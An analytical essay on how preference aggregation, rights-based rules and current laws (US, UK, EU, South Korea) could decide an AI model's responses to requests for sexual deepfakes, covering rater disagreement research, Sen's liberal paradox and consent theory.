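Jury learning requires the developer to choose explicitly whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater would score the toxicity of an online comment. The developer then sets the composition of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many such juries from the raters in the dataset, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

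The system averages scores from a chosen mix of raters, so it weights their judgments by intensity. For FINDING, a typical jury would refuse if it included at least five women. If jurors cast equal votes instead, it would need at least nine women. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which would show a developer how much the decision depends on who is judging.

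Information about individual raters improved predictions much more than information about their groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model missed a rater's score by 0.90 on average. Information about the rater's group reduced the error to 0.81, and information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from differences between people that demographics did not capture.

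Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. The comparison changed both the choice of jurors and the accuracy of the predictions, so some of this difference may come from the more accurate predictions. The moderators gave non-white and non-binary people a far larger share of seats than they had in the original dataset. Both women and men got a smaller share, although Gordon and colleagues suggest adding women when a comment is misogynistic.

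A jury can include only the kinds of people who are in the dataset, and only if the dataset records the relevant traits, so a jury might include no deepfake victims.

### Scoring models on contested cases

Experiments with classifiers, which label content instead of writing it, seem to contradict the large effects that Ali and colleagues found. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) re-analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. It compared classifiers trained on the majority label, on the proportion of raters who chose each label, and on each rater's labels separately.

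| Training method | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when raters disagreed | Average confidence in errors between hate and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate raters | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can recover what the majority label discards. But they scored every model against the majority label, which is itself unreliable when raters disagree. Suppose a share *p* of the population would call a post hateful and everyone else would call it offensive. Among cases where three random raters split two to one, the majority says "hateful" with probability

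3*p*²(1 − *p*) / [3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²] = *p*

If opinion is divided 60–40, a model that always gives the majority answer is still marked wrong 40% of the time, so an accuracy of 58% may be close to the best possible. The fall in confidence is more informative, because a model trained on raters' separate judgments was less confident when it was wrong.

In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, a disagreement in degree. In the other 57.4%, at least one rater called the post normal. Raters also marked the words that influenced them, and those who chose different labels marked words that overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed. The disputes over degree therefore seem to come from raters judging the same content differently, not from carelessness.

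Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar pattern in 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist. Models misclassified 30–45% of the contested comments, where the raters disagreed, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. The three training methods scored almost identically at predicting the majority's verdict, averaging 0.751 to 0.755. Training on proportions brought predictions closer to the raters' actual division on contested comments, but made them less accurate on unanimous ones.

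The verdicts hardly changed, which is unsurprising. If two of three raters call a comment sexist, a model trained on proportions is trained to predict 67%. The researchers then count anything from 50% upwards as sexist, so the result is the same as a majority vote. Keeping disagreement in the training data makes little difference if the final step removes it. Each group also had two men and one woman, so a woman who disagreed with both men was always outvoted.

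None of these models identified contested comments reliably, so a developer would find it hard to rely on them to send contested requests to human reviewers. The best model scored 0.67 on a measure where chance gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead proposes giving comparisons more weight in training when reliable raters agree. Comparisons on which raters disagree would then probably provide a weak signal in either direction, leaving the model closer to its earlier behavior.

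### Letting raters accept several responses

Some apparent disagreement may come from forcing raters to choose one response. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when people would have been content with another response. They let Malaysian participants accept as many responses as they liked, and participants accepted more than one in 70% of cases. On 41% of prompts, no single response had the most support.

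The first two of the three responses had majority support on almost the same number of prompts, 79 and 80. Picking one winner per prompt, however, gave the first response 57 wins, against 36 and 14 for the other two. Its lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke ties. They did not train a model, so whether collecting acceptances would change a model's behaviour is untested.

Changing the aggregation method could change the verdicts on the test requests. For example, everyone could accept the option they prefer, and people with a score of −1 or +1 could accept the other option too. In FINDING, the 20 women at +1 would then accept a refusal, which raises its support from 45 to 65, while support for compliance stays at 55. The model would therefore refuse, even though no one's opinion had changed.

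If raters at −2 or +2 also accept both options, all 100 raters accept a refusal of PARODY and only 80 accept compliance. The model would then refuse MAKING, FINDING and PARODY but still write the fiction. If raters at −3 or +3 accept both as well, it would refuse FICTION too. A developer would have to ask raters directly what they could accept to find out which verdict applies.

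## Rights-based rules

Under every method described so far, a model would make a sexual image of an unwilling person if enough raters wanted it to. A rights-based rule is meant to prevent this by first removing every response that would violate any of a list of protected claims, then using the ratings to choose among the rest.

In the earlier example with three responses to FINDING, compliance won a majority vote, while the refusal with an explanation won under Borda count. If a claim rules out compliance, only the two refusals are left. Since 90% of raters prefer the explained one, both methods now select it. A refusal always remains available unless the list also includes a claim to the model's help, such as a victim's claim to help getting images taken down.

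Training can only approximate the removal. A developer might, for example, subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that violates a claim. The 80–20 split on PARODY makes the reward for compliance higher than the reward for refusal by log 4, or about 1.39. A penalty of 2.77 on compliance reverses the gap. If the starting model is equally likely to do either and β is 0.1, the trained model then refuses 99.9999% of the time, whereas without the penalty it would comply 99.9999% of the time. A larger penalty makes violations rarer but never impossible, and any penalty works only if the system recognises the violation.

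### How much a claim can withstand

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even reducing violations of rights. Suppose a user asks a developer's model for an image that would violate someone's rights, and the developer expects that the user, if refused, will make five such images with a tool that has no safeguards. A developer trying to minimise violations would have a reason to comply, but one bound by a side constraint would refuse, because the constraint applies to what its own model does. Nozick left open whether such constraints could give way to avert a catastrophe.

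Ronald Dworkin argues in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that rights act as trumps, which means they override ordinary gains in general welfare but can yield to a competing right or an emergency. The raters' amusement would not justify PARODY. A detective's need to find deepfakes to identify the victims might justify an exception for FINDING.

It is hard to say how large a gain has to be before it stops being ordinary. A threshold on the total score doesn't work well, because the total grows with the number of raters. PARODY's total is +40 for every 100 raters, so a threshold of 1,000 would protect the politician if there were 2,000 raters (a total of +800) but not if there were 3,000 (+1,200).

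T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) avoids this by comparing people one at a time. In Scanlon's example, a technician trapped at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that no number of disappointed viewers could justify leaving him there, because none of them has nearly as much at stake as he does. By the same reasoning, no number of raters at +2 could outweigh a politician at −10. But this approach still needs at least a rough common scale for comparing one person's stakes with another's.

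### Filtering preferences

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes output filters, which remove options regardless of what people want, from input filters, which remove some preferences before anyone adds them up. The rules above are output filters. Goodin argues that ignoring some preferences can be a way of respecting people, because they often have wishes they would not want anyone to act on.

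Dworkin objected mainly to counting external preferences, which concern what happens to other people rather than one's own life. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their votes, swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting that treats theatregoers unequally.

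Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, but he wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In PARODY, if malice motivated more than 20 of the 80 supporters, removing their scores would make the total negative, and the model would refuse.

A filter on external preferences could have the stranger effect of excluding every objection while still counting the support. None of the raters is the person in the images, so all their objections are arguably external. The supporters' preferences are personal if we assume that they might want such content themselves.

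| Scores counted | MAKING | FINDING | FICTION | PARODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | −708 | −80 | −60 | +40 |
| No objections | +18 | +160 | +210 | +160 |
| No objections, except women's to MAKING and FINDING | −414 | −20 | +210 | +160 |

The strict version, in the second row, makes the model comply with everything, including MAKING. Adding a score of −10 for the person depicted would only reduce MAKING's total to +8, because the filter has removed everyone else's concern for the victim along with their prejudices.

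The third row shows the result if women who object to MAKING and FINDING fear becoming victims themselves, which makes their preferences personal. This result is more sensible, but a developer would have to know why each rater objected. Dworkin thought that in practice nobody could reliably separate personal preferences from external ones. That was part of his case for rights, which take a decision out of the vote when external preferences are likely to determine it.

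Philosophers also disagree about which side's preferences are external. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin argued that bans on pornography often rest on contempt for how other people live. The objectors to FICTION seem to fit this description. Rae Langton replied in 1990 that Dworkin's own principle could justify restricting pornography, because consumers' preferences may depend on believing that women are worth less than men. If the men who support FINDING believe this, a consistent filter would remove their scores too.

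### The consent claim on the four requests

Suppose the list contains a single claim, that nobody may depict a person sexually without that person's consent.

| Request | Does compliance violate the claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAKING | Yes | Refuse |
| FINDING | Only with a further premise | Refuse if the developer accepts the premise |
| FICTION | No, because it depicts no real person | Comply by majority vote, refuse by sum of scores |
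| PARODY | Yes | Refuse |

No change in the raters could reverse the results for MAKING and PARODY. The raters decide FICTION, so the developer still needs an aggregation rule for requests that violate no claim. Under a majority vote, the model would write the fiction and refuse the other three requests.

FINDING needs a further premise because the image already exists. Whoever made the image has already violated the claim, and searching for it depicts nobody. The developer could add that each new viewing without consent wrongs the depicted person again, or that a model should not help anyone profit from someone else's wrong. Either premise would let a victim search for images of herself. The detective's search is harder to judge because it would violate a claim against new viewings but would not profit from the original wrong.

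People may find either premise less obvious than the claim itself, since respondents in Brigham and colleagues' survey objected much less often to someone seeking out a fake video of them than to someone creating one.

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, argue that most harms from generated likenesses arise only when someone distributes them, partly because whoever generates an image knows it is artificial. On this view, helping people find an image could do more damage than making one that stays private. Their reason seems weaker for sexual images, which appear to do much the same harm even when viewers know they are fake, but the size of the audience surely matters.

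### Sen's liberal paradox

Protecting individual rights can conflict even with a weaker form of the Pareto principle than the one Harsanyi used. Amartya Sen proved this in a paper that starts from a common complaint about majority rule. If you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would like them to be white. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that no rule can meet three conditions:

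- It works whatever preferences people have.
- It never chooses an option if everyone prefers some other available option (the weak Pareto principle).
- At least two people each have a protected choice, meaning a pair of options between which their own preference decides.

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

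| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers that nobody read it, which eliminates "Prude reads it". Lewd has the right to choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it, which eliminates "nobody reads it". Only "Lewd reads it" is left, but the Pareto principle eliminates that too, because both of them prefer "Prude reads it".

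The same argument works whenever two people's protected pairs share one option. If the pairs are identical, the conflict arises whenever the two people disagree about them. If the pairs share no option, suppose Prude decides between *a* and *b*, and Lewd between *c* and *d*. Let Prude rank them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and Lewd rank them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and let everyone else also prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*. Prude's choice eliminates *b* and Lewd's eliminates *d*. The Pareto principle eliminates *c* because everyone prefers *b*, and *a* because everyone prefers *d*. If everyone ranks all other options below these four, the Pareto principle eliminates those too, and no option remains.

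Mishra applies the theorem to preference training and concludes that no model trained democratically can respect every user's private preferences. This goes further than Sen's result. Sen showed that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict, not that the preferences of actual raters do. In the book example, the conflict arises because each person cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself.

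Sen thought the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw the opposite lesson from a similar result. They argue that anyone who values fairness for its own sake must sometimes favour a legal rule that makes everybody worse off, and they treat this as a serious problem for fairness.

### Waivers, constraints and permissions

Allan Gibbard (1974) replied that people may bargain their rights away. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore has a reason to give up his right and read the book, which Lewd also prefers to reading it himself.

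A separate question is whether a person should be able to give up a right permanently. *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) describes a mine owner who employs only workers who agree to attend a particular church. If freedom of worship is alienable, a worker who signs the contract no longer decides alone whether to go, whereas an inalienable right would let him take the job and still stay at home on Sunday.

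Consent to a sexual image works better as a waiver that covers one use than as a permanent transfer. The Bangladeshi woman who made intimate videos with her boyfriend had agreed to make them, but not to let him send them to her husband. If the right to control such images were alienable, people could lose it for good by signing an actor's contract or accepting an app's terms of service. Making the right waivable but inalienable lets them consent to one image without losing control over the next.

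Nozick answered Sen by arguing that rights limit society's options rather than rank them. People exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. In Sen's example, Prude declines the book and Lewd picks it up, which leaves society nothing to decide. Giving rights priority avoids the contradiction but doesn't remove the conflict, since both men would still have preferred a different outcome. The rights-based rule for AI models has the same structure.

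*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes Sen's own solution, which resembles Dworkin's filter. It relies on a liberal individual who wants their preferences to count only when compatible with what other people want within their own protected spheres. If either man in the example is liberal in this sense, their shared preference for Prude to read the book no longer counts, and Lewd reads it.

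Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura (1992) objected to Sen's definition of a right. They describe rights as permissions in a game, where each person may choose certain actions and the outcome depends on what everyone does. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's choice. Ann would most like both of them to wear white, but the worst outcome for her is to wear white while Ben wears blue. She cautiously picks blue, and Ben picks white. Ann would have preferred the outcome where both wear white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in her own shirt, so under Sen's definition society has violated her right, even though nobody interfered with her choice.

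How a right is defined matters for people who would be flattered if a partner made a fake sexual video of them. If a right only means that the person's preference decides, a model that correctly predicted they would be pleased could make the video without asking. If a right limits what others may do without permission, the model would need their consent first. The second definition seems closer to what most people mean by consent.

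Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, distinguish active rights, which let someone do a particular thing, from passive rights, which only protect them from what others do. The claim against sexual depiction is mainly passive, so a person has it even if they never learn of the request, though their power to consent is active. Pattanaik and Xu add that some rights forbid an action only when it has a certain motive, while others forbid it regardless. The claim used here applies whatever the motive, so a user who means the image as a joke or a compliment gets the same answer as one who wants revenge.

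Gotoh and colleagues cite proofs that natural variants of the paradox survive even when rights are treated as permissions. In the book example, both men act within their permissions, and both would still prefer a different result.

### The absent depicted person

The conflict between rights and the Pareto principle is much less serious for deepfakes than for the book, because the depicted person is usually not a rater. Suppose all 100 raters wanted the model to comply with PARODY. The Pareto principle would support complying only if everyone affected agreed, and nobody has asked the politician depicted. The developer could therefore overrule the raters without violating the principle.

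A real conflict arises only if the depicted person also prefers compliance. Someone who does can usually waive the claim, which leaves people who would be happy with an image but haven't said so. They may lose something from a refusal, but probably much less than other people would lose from unwanted images.

This situation also differs from Sen's example, in which two people have rights over different choices. A user might claim a right to make any image in private, but that would concern the same choice as the depicted person's claim. The two claims would contradict each other whatever anyone else preferred, and the developer would have to decide which to recognise.

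A developer could try to address the absence of depicted people by recruiting raters who have appeared in deepfakes. Their information would be valuable, but they would be a small minority and would usually lose, even under an intensity-weighted rule, as the politician in PARODY would. The argument for a right is that the depicted person should be able to veto the outcome as well as contribute a rating.

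The model has no way to find out whether the depicted person would use that veto, so it has to assume an answer. If it assumes refusal, it will turn away some couples in which both people agreed to the image. If it accepts every user's claim that the other person has consented, the veto will protect hardly anyone, because users can easily lie.

### Who chooses the list

A rights-based rule limits what raters decide, but someone still has to decide which rights to protect. If the developer decides, its values replace those of the raters. If the public decides, people's conflicting judgements about rights have to be combined, which raises the original problem again. The economist M. J. Farrell suggested in 1976 that society should not vote on options that differ only in somebody's private affairs. In a passage that Gotoh and colleagues quote, he admitted that deciding which matters are private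 would itself be a major political battle.

Sen similarly objected that people who describe rights as permissions in a game still need a reason to permit some actions and forbid others. Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, respond by letting people have preferences about the procedure as well as the outcome. For example, someone might care both who wins an election and that an election is held. Gotoh and colleagues build on this and identify the conditions under which a society can choose rights that give each person control over purely private matters, while respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator.

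This proves that a collective choice of rights is possible in principle, but sexual deepfakes don't clearly belong in the protected category. Gotoh and colleagues contrast the colour of someone's shirt, which is clearly private, with smoking in a public space, where one person's freedom to smoke conflicts with another's claim to clean air and society has to decide which takes priority. A user might see a deepfake as private, while the depicted person sees it as something done to them.

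Still, choosing a general claim is different from voting on each request. People who rate PARODY have one unpopular politician in mind, but people who vote on a claim must also consider politicians they admire, their friends and themselves. Almost anyone could be depicted, so the vote in a sense includes the interests of depicted people.

Voting on a general claim can also give a different result from voting on each type of request separately. Suppose the model receives MAKING, FINDING and PARODY requests equally often. Their scores add up to −748, so an intensity-weighted vote would support a claim that covers all three, although PARODY passes when raters vote on it alone. PARODY requests would have to be almost 20 times as common as each of the others to reverse this. A majority vote could support or reject the general claim, depending on how the raters' views on the three requests overlap.

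Another option is to seek agreement instead of adding up preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate standards for it that fit its social role. Such negotiations could fail, and powerful groups might dominate them. Rights-based rules also depend on a prior choice, but so do majority rule and intensity-weighted rules, because someone has to choose the rule and the raters.

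### What the claim covers

People who agree on a right can disagree about what it covers. A picture of a woman without her veil may be a serious violation in one community and an ordinary portrait in another. A developer who defined "sexual" by a list of body parts would miss this violation.

Since the claim belongs to the depicted person, the most natural approach is to apply that person's own standard of intimacy. But the model usually has no information about that standard, and someone with a very broad one could block harmless pictures. A reasonable compromise is to put the core cases, such as realistic nudity, on the list and let people from the depicted person's community judge the uncertain ones. Their judgements would be evidence about what the claim covers, not votes on whether to respect it.

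It can also be unclear whether an image depicts a particular person. Bariach and colleagues conclude from a series of court cases that a likeness exists when viewers could take the image to be of that person, and that there is no objective test. The singer Ariana Grande sued a clothing company over a model who looked strikingly like her. Israel's Supreme Court found that viewers would not confuse an actor in a coffee advert with George Clooney, because the advert was mocking a competitor whose adverts featured him. FICTION could raise the same difficulty if an "invented" character closely resembled a celebrity. Raters can help with this too, by saying whether they recognise anyone.

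Satire is harder because it brings in a competing right. Ridicule of politicians is an important part of free expression, and someone could reasonably see refusing PARODY as protecting the powerful. The best reply is that the claim rules out only one way of mocking the politician. The model can still write a savage sketch or draw an unflattering cartoon, and the ratings can be used to choose between them. This reply is less convincing when the satire is about the politician's sexual hypocrisy. Dworkin's version of rights allows one right to limit another, so it could make an exception for an obvious caricature while still ruling out a realistic image.

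Mapping Ignorance describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle even when the theory allows for people describing the same thing differently. For example, what one person calls satire, another may call abuse.

### Degree and uncertainty

A developer can use raters' severity judgments when writing an absolute rule, to decide which claims deserve protection and where their boundaries lie. The developer does not then reconsider severity for each request, so the rule treats a crude drawing and a realistic video the same way if both violate the claim. Claims are not absolute in Scanlon's approach, which leaves some room for severity because a claim yields to comparable stakes for another individual.

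Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Suppose each of 1,000 requests for pictures of fictional characters has a 1% chance of producing a recognisable sexual image of a real person. If the model may take no risk of a violation, it must refuse them all, and it could hardly ever produce a sexual image of an invented adult. If it may accept risks below 5%, it can comply with every request, but the chance of at least one violation is more than 99.99%.

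Philosophers such as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have pressed this difficulty against absolute moral rules in general. The developer could instead limit the expected number of violations across all requests. Here, complying with every request would produce about ten. That seems a sensible way to run a large system, but the developer would have to decide how many violations are acceptable, which a strict believer in side constraints would refuse to do.

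### Private images and imagination

The philosopher Carl Öhman imagines a sexual deepfake that its maker cannot share and the depicted person can never find out about. Most people would still call making it wrong, but they don't usually condemn a private sexual fantasy about the same person. Neither affects the person's reputation or wellbeing, and both rearrange information that is already public. Öhman calls the problem of justifying these different judgments the pervert's dilemma.

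His solution is to look at the whole practice rather than a single video. He argues that the video, taken in isolation, is no worse than a fantasy. But deepfakes as a phenomenon help reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single one can be shown to do so, whereas the mere existence of sexual fantasies does not.

This gives an AI developer a good reason to refuse MAKING. An individual user can say that one more private video makes no difference, but a developer sets a policy for everyone who makes such requests, so its decision is about the whole practice. A developer also can't guarantee the conditions of Öhman's example, because an image file, unlike a fantasy, can leak or be stolen.

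This argument is a weaker basis for a claim that protects everyone equally. Öhman thinks a sexual deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of former president George W. Bush, since mocking rich and powerful men is arguably not a social problem. By that reasoning, it would be hard to refuse PARODY if the politician were a powerful man. The surveys in which more men than women report being victims also suggest that the practice is less one-sided than it appears from public websites.

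Other philosophers start from the depicted person. Stone's *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* summarises Benn's view that using anyone's likeness in such content requires their permission, even when AI generates it. De Ruiter (2021) argues that our image and voice are so closely tied to our identity that protection against hyper-realistic manipulation of them should be a fundamental moral right. Under both views, Bush has as much protection as Lawrence, however common deepfakes are. A deepfake would then differ from a fantasy because a realistic image exists outside the maker's mind and can represent the person to others. Öhman would probably reply that nobody else sees the image in his example.

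The views also differ on a man who draws realistic sexual pictures of women he has seen and then destroys them. Öhman leans towards calling this merely creepy, because it isn't a common practice that contributes to women's oppression, though it could become one. On Benn's view, it would be natural to say that he needed their permission.

People can accept an activity between willing participants and still think that forcing it on someone is especially bad. Someone who sees nothing wrong with boxing can consistently think it worse to punch a stranger than to tap one on the shoulder. Räsänen (2026) disagrees in the case of sexual images, arguing in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that people who accept online sex work cannot consistently judge sexual deepfakes worse than non-sexual ones. This argument is stronger against people who think sex has no special significance. They might have to extend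 the claim against sexual deepfakes to every realistic fake, including the videos of people playing sport in the survey by Brigham and colleagues.

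## How laws and developers' rules treat sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a rights-based rule for sexual deepfakes. A legislature establishes a general right by majority vote, and each case then depends largely on whether the depicted person consented, whatever anyone else thinks of the image. Severity affects the maximum sentence and sometimes how the offence is defined. Countries largely agree on how to treat sharing these images, but differ on making and viewing them privately.

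### Sharing

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an adult online. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. A publisher is guilty only if four conditions hold:

- The depicted person did not consent to publication.
- They had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image does not concern a matter of public interest.
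- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the image did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 18 months for threatening to publish. The last condition takes severity into account, but only harm to the person depicted counts. It also makes the crime narrower than it would be under a rule based only on consent, because someone who publishes an image as a compliment commits no crime under this Act if the image does no harm.

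Under the Act, agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication, so consent is a waiver for one use only.

The Act covers only images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. This excludes crude fakes, and a defendant might argue that it also excludes clearly labelled ones. But labelling a sexual deepfake as fake does little to reduce how harmful people think it is.

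Platforms must also remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the depicted person and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty in May 2026. The depicted person therefore has a veto that doesn't depend on majority support, but only after the image is published.

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent has been a specific offence since January 2024, and the law treats fakes like real photographs. The basic offence does not require intent to cause harm, so someone who shares a deepfake as a joke can be guilty. The maximum sentence is longer if the person intended to humiliate the victim or to obtain sexual gratification. In September 2026, the UK's communications regulator warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread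 of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

EU countries have until June 2027 to apply a 2024 directive on violence against women. The directive requires them to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes but not creating them, as *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) explains. This requirement applies only when someone makes the images accessible to the public and doing so is likely to cause serious harm. A man who shows a deepfake to one friend might therefore fall outside it, although member states can pass stricter laws.

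### Making, possessing and viewing

Public opinion leans towards criminalising the creation of sexual deepfakes too, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not criminalise it, and American state laws vary. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviewed 63 state laws and found that several criminalise creation without clearly defining who the creator is. The creator could be the user who typed the request, the company that runs the app or the developer of the underlying model.

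The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in Britain to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. These provisions took effect in February 2026. The government had first proposed to punish only people who acted for sexual gratification or to cause distress, but Parliament based the offence on consent instead, so prosecutors do not have to prove a motive.

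South Korea's law goes furthest. In September 2024, after the discovery of Telegram groups that circulated deepfakes of students and teachers, its parliament made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view a sexual deepfake, with a maximum sentence of three years. It also raised the maximum for making or distributing one to seven years and dropped the requirement that the maker intended to distribute it. Unlike Western definitions, South Korea's covers altered images that could arouse sexual desire or cause sexual shame, so a court can consider how an image would affect the person in it without having to check a list of body parts.

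Denmark has proposed giving everyone a right under copyright law over realistic digital imitations of their own face, voice and body. The right would cover far more than sexual images, with an exception for parody and satire. Matlach and colleagues say Denmark was still exploring the measure in May 2026. They point out that victims could use the existing procedures for removing copyright-infringing material.

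| Law | Making | Sharing | Possessing or viewing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Crime, if it does harm or the publisher intends harm | Not covered | In force; removal duty since May 2026 |
| Offences in England and Wales | Crime without consent | Crime without consent | Not covered | In force since 2024 (sharing) and 2026 (making) |
| EU directive on violence against women | Not covered | Crime, if public and likely to do serious harm | Not covered | Member states must comply by June 2027 |
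| South Korean law | Crime, up to 7 years | Crime, up to 7 years | Crime, up to 3 years | In force since October 2024 |
| Danish proposal | Mainly concerns publication | Depicted person can demand removal | Not covered | Under consideration in May 2026 |

The order of these restrictions resembles the order in the surveys, where respondents were firmest about distribution and least sure about viewing. South Korea's criminal sentences follow the same order, but its law does not simply reflect how severely South Koreans judge the harm. In the 2023 survey, they stood out for demanding stronger laws, not for greater sympathy with victims.

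These differences matter most for FINDING. In South Korea, a user who opens the images commits a crime, so a model that located them would be helping with one. The American and British offences above may apply to the person who published the images, but they don't apply to a user who looks for them. A model trained only to avoid helping users break the law could therefore respond differently in each country.

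### The EU ban on undressing tools

The EU deals with the private making of sexual deepfakes by regulating the AI systems people use to make them. Its ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 to amend the AI Act didn't include the ban. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. By then Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an international scandal.

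The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) protects any identifiable person against realistic images, video or audio of their intimate parts, or of them engaged in sexual activity, unless they have given explicit and specific consent. A company that supplies an AI system breaks the ban if the system is intended for making such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification and the company has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Fines for prohibited practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

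The second test addresses the problem that uncertainty poses for absolute rights. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The law therefore allows some failures. If a system received a million requests like MAKING and stopped 99.9% of them, it would still produce 1,000 images. Regulators would have to decide whether that is good enough, and the answer will change as safeguards improve.

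The ban on use applies only to someone who uses a system for the purpose of making such images, so an accidental output does not count. It also generally excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes, because the AI Act does not usually treat them as "deployers", the category of user it regulates. A person who makes a deepfake at home is therefore generally subject to national criminal law rather than the AI Act, which still applies to the company that supplied the system.

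Of the test requests, the ban covers MAKING. It does not cover FICTION, because it applies only to identifiable people, or FINDING, because searching neither generates nor alters an image. PARODY depends on how the image looks. A cartoonish or physically impossible body is allowed, but a realistic one is not, even in an absurd setting, because the test applies to the person's face, voice and body, not the scene around them. This is close to the compromise suggested earlier for satire, and the text justifies it as a proportionate limit on free expression.

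The EU's definition of intimacy is much narrower than what many of the countries discussed above consider a sexual image. It explicitly excludes partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. A fabricated video of a Bangladeshi woman kissing a man would probably fall outside the ban, although it could end her marriage. So would the images Matlach and colleagues describe, in which people used AI to remove Muslim women's hijabs. The EU has in effect chosen one community's standard, with the advantage that companies can apply it without knowing anything about the person depicted.

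Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said the victims of undressing apps were "overwhelmingly women", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The legal text also mentions women in particular. Legislators used the unequal harm as a reason to adopt the protection, but they gave it to everyone, including men. A developer could likewise use women's severity ratings as a reason to adopt a rule that protects everyone.

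Minnesota has banned undressing technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology news site, has little sympathy for xAI and says people should shun undressing apps, but he considers the law far too broad and thinks it probably violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

### Developers' written rules

Developers publish two kinds of document that apply to requests for sexual deepfakes. A usage policy sets out what customers may do, and the company can suspend those who break it, but a ban in the policy does not by itself make a model refuse. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the model should respond, and developers use it in training.

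The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec banned sexual content absolutely only if it involved minors. Models were also supposed to avoid erotica and depictions of non-consensual sex, except in contexts such as science, news and art. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit non-consensual intimate content, as well as the use of someone's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about its authenticity. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, so the boundaries may have moved.

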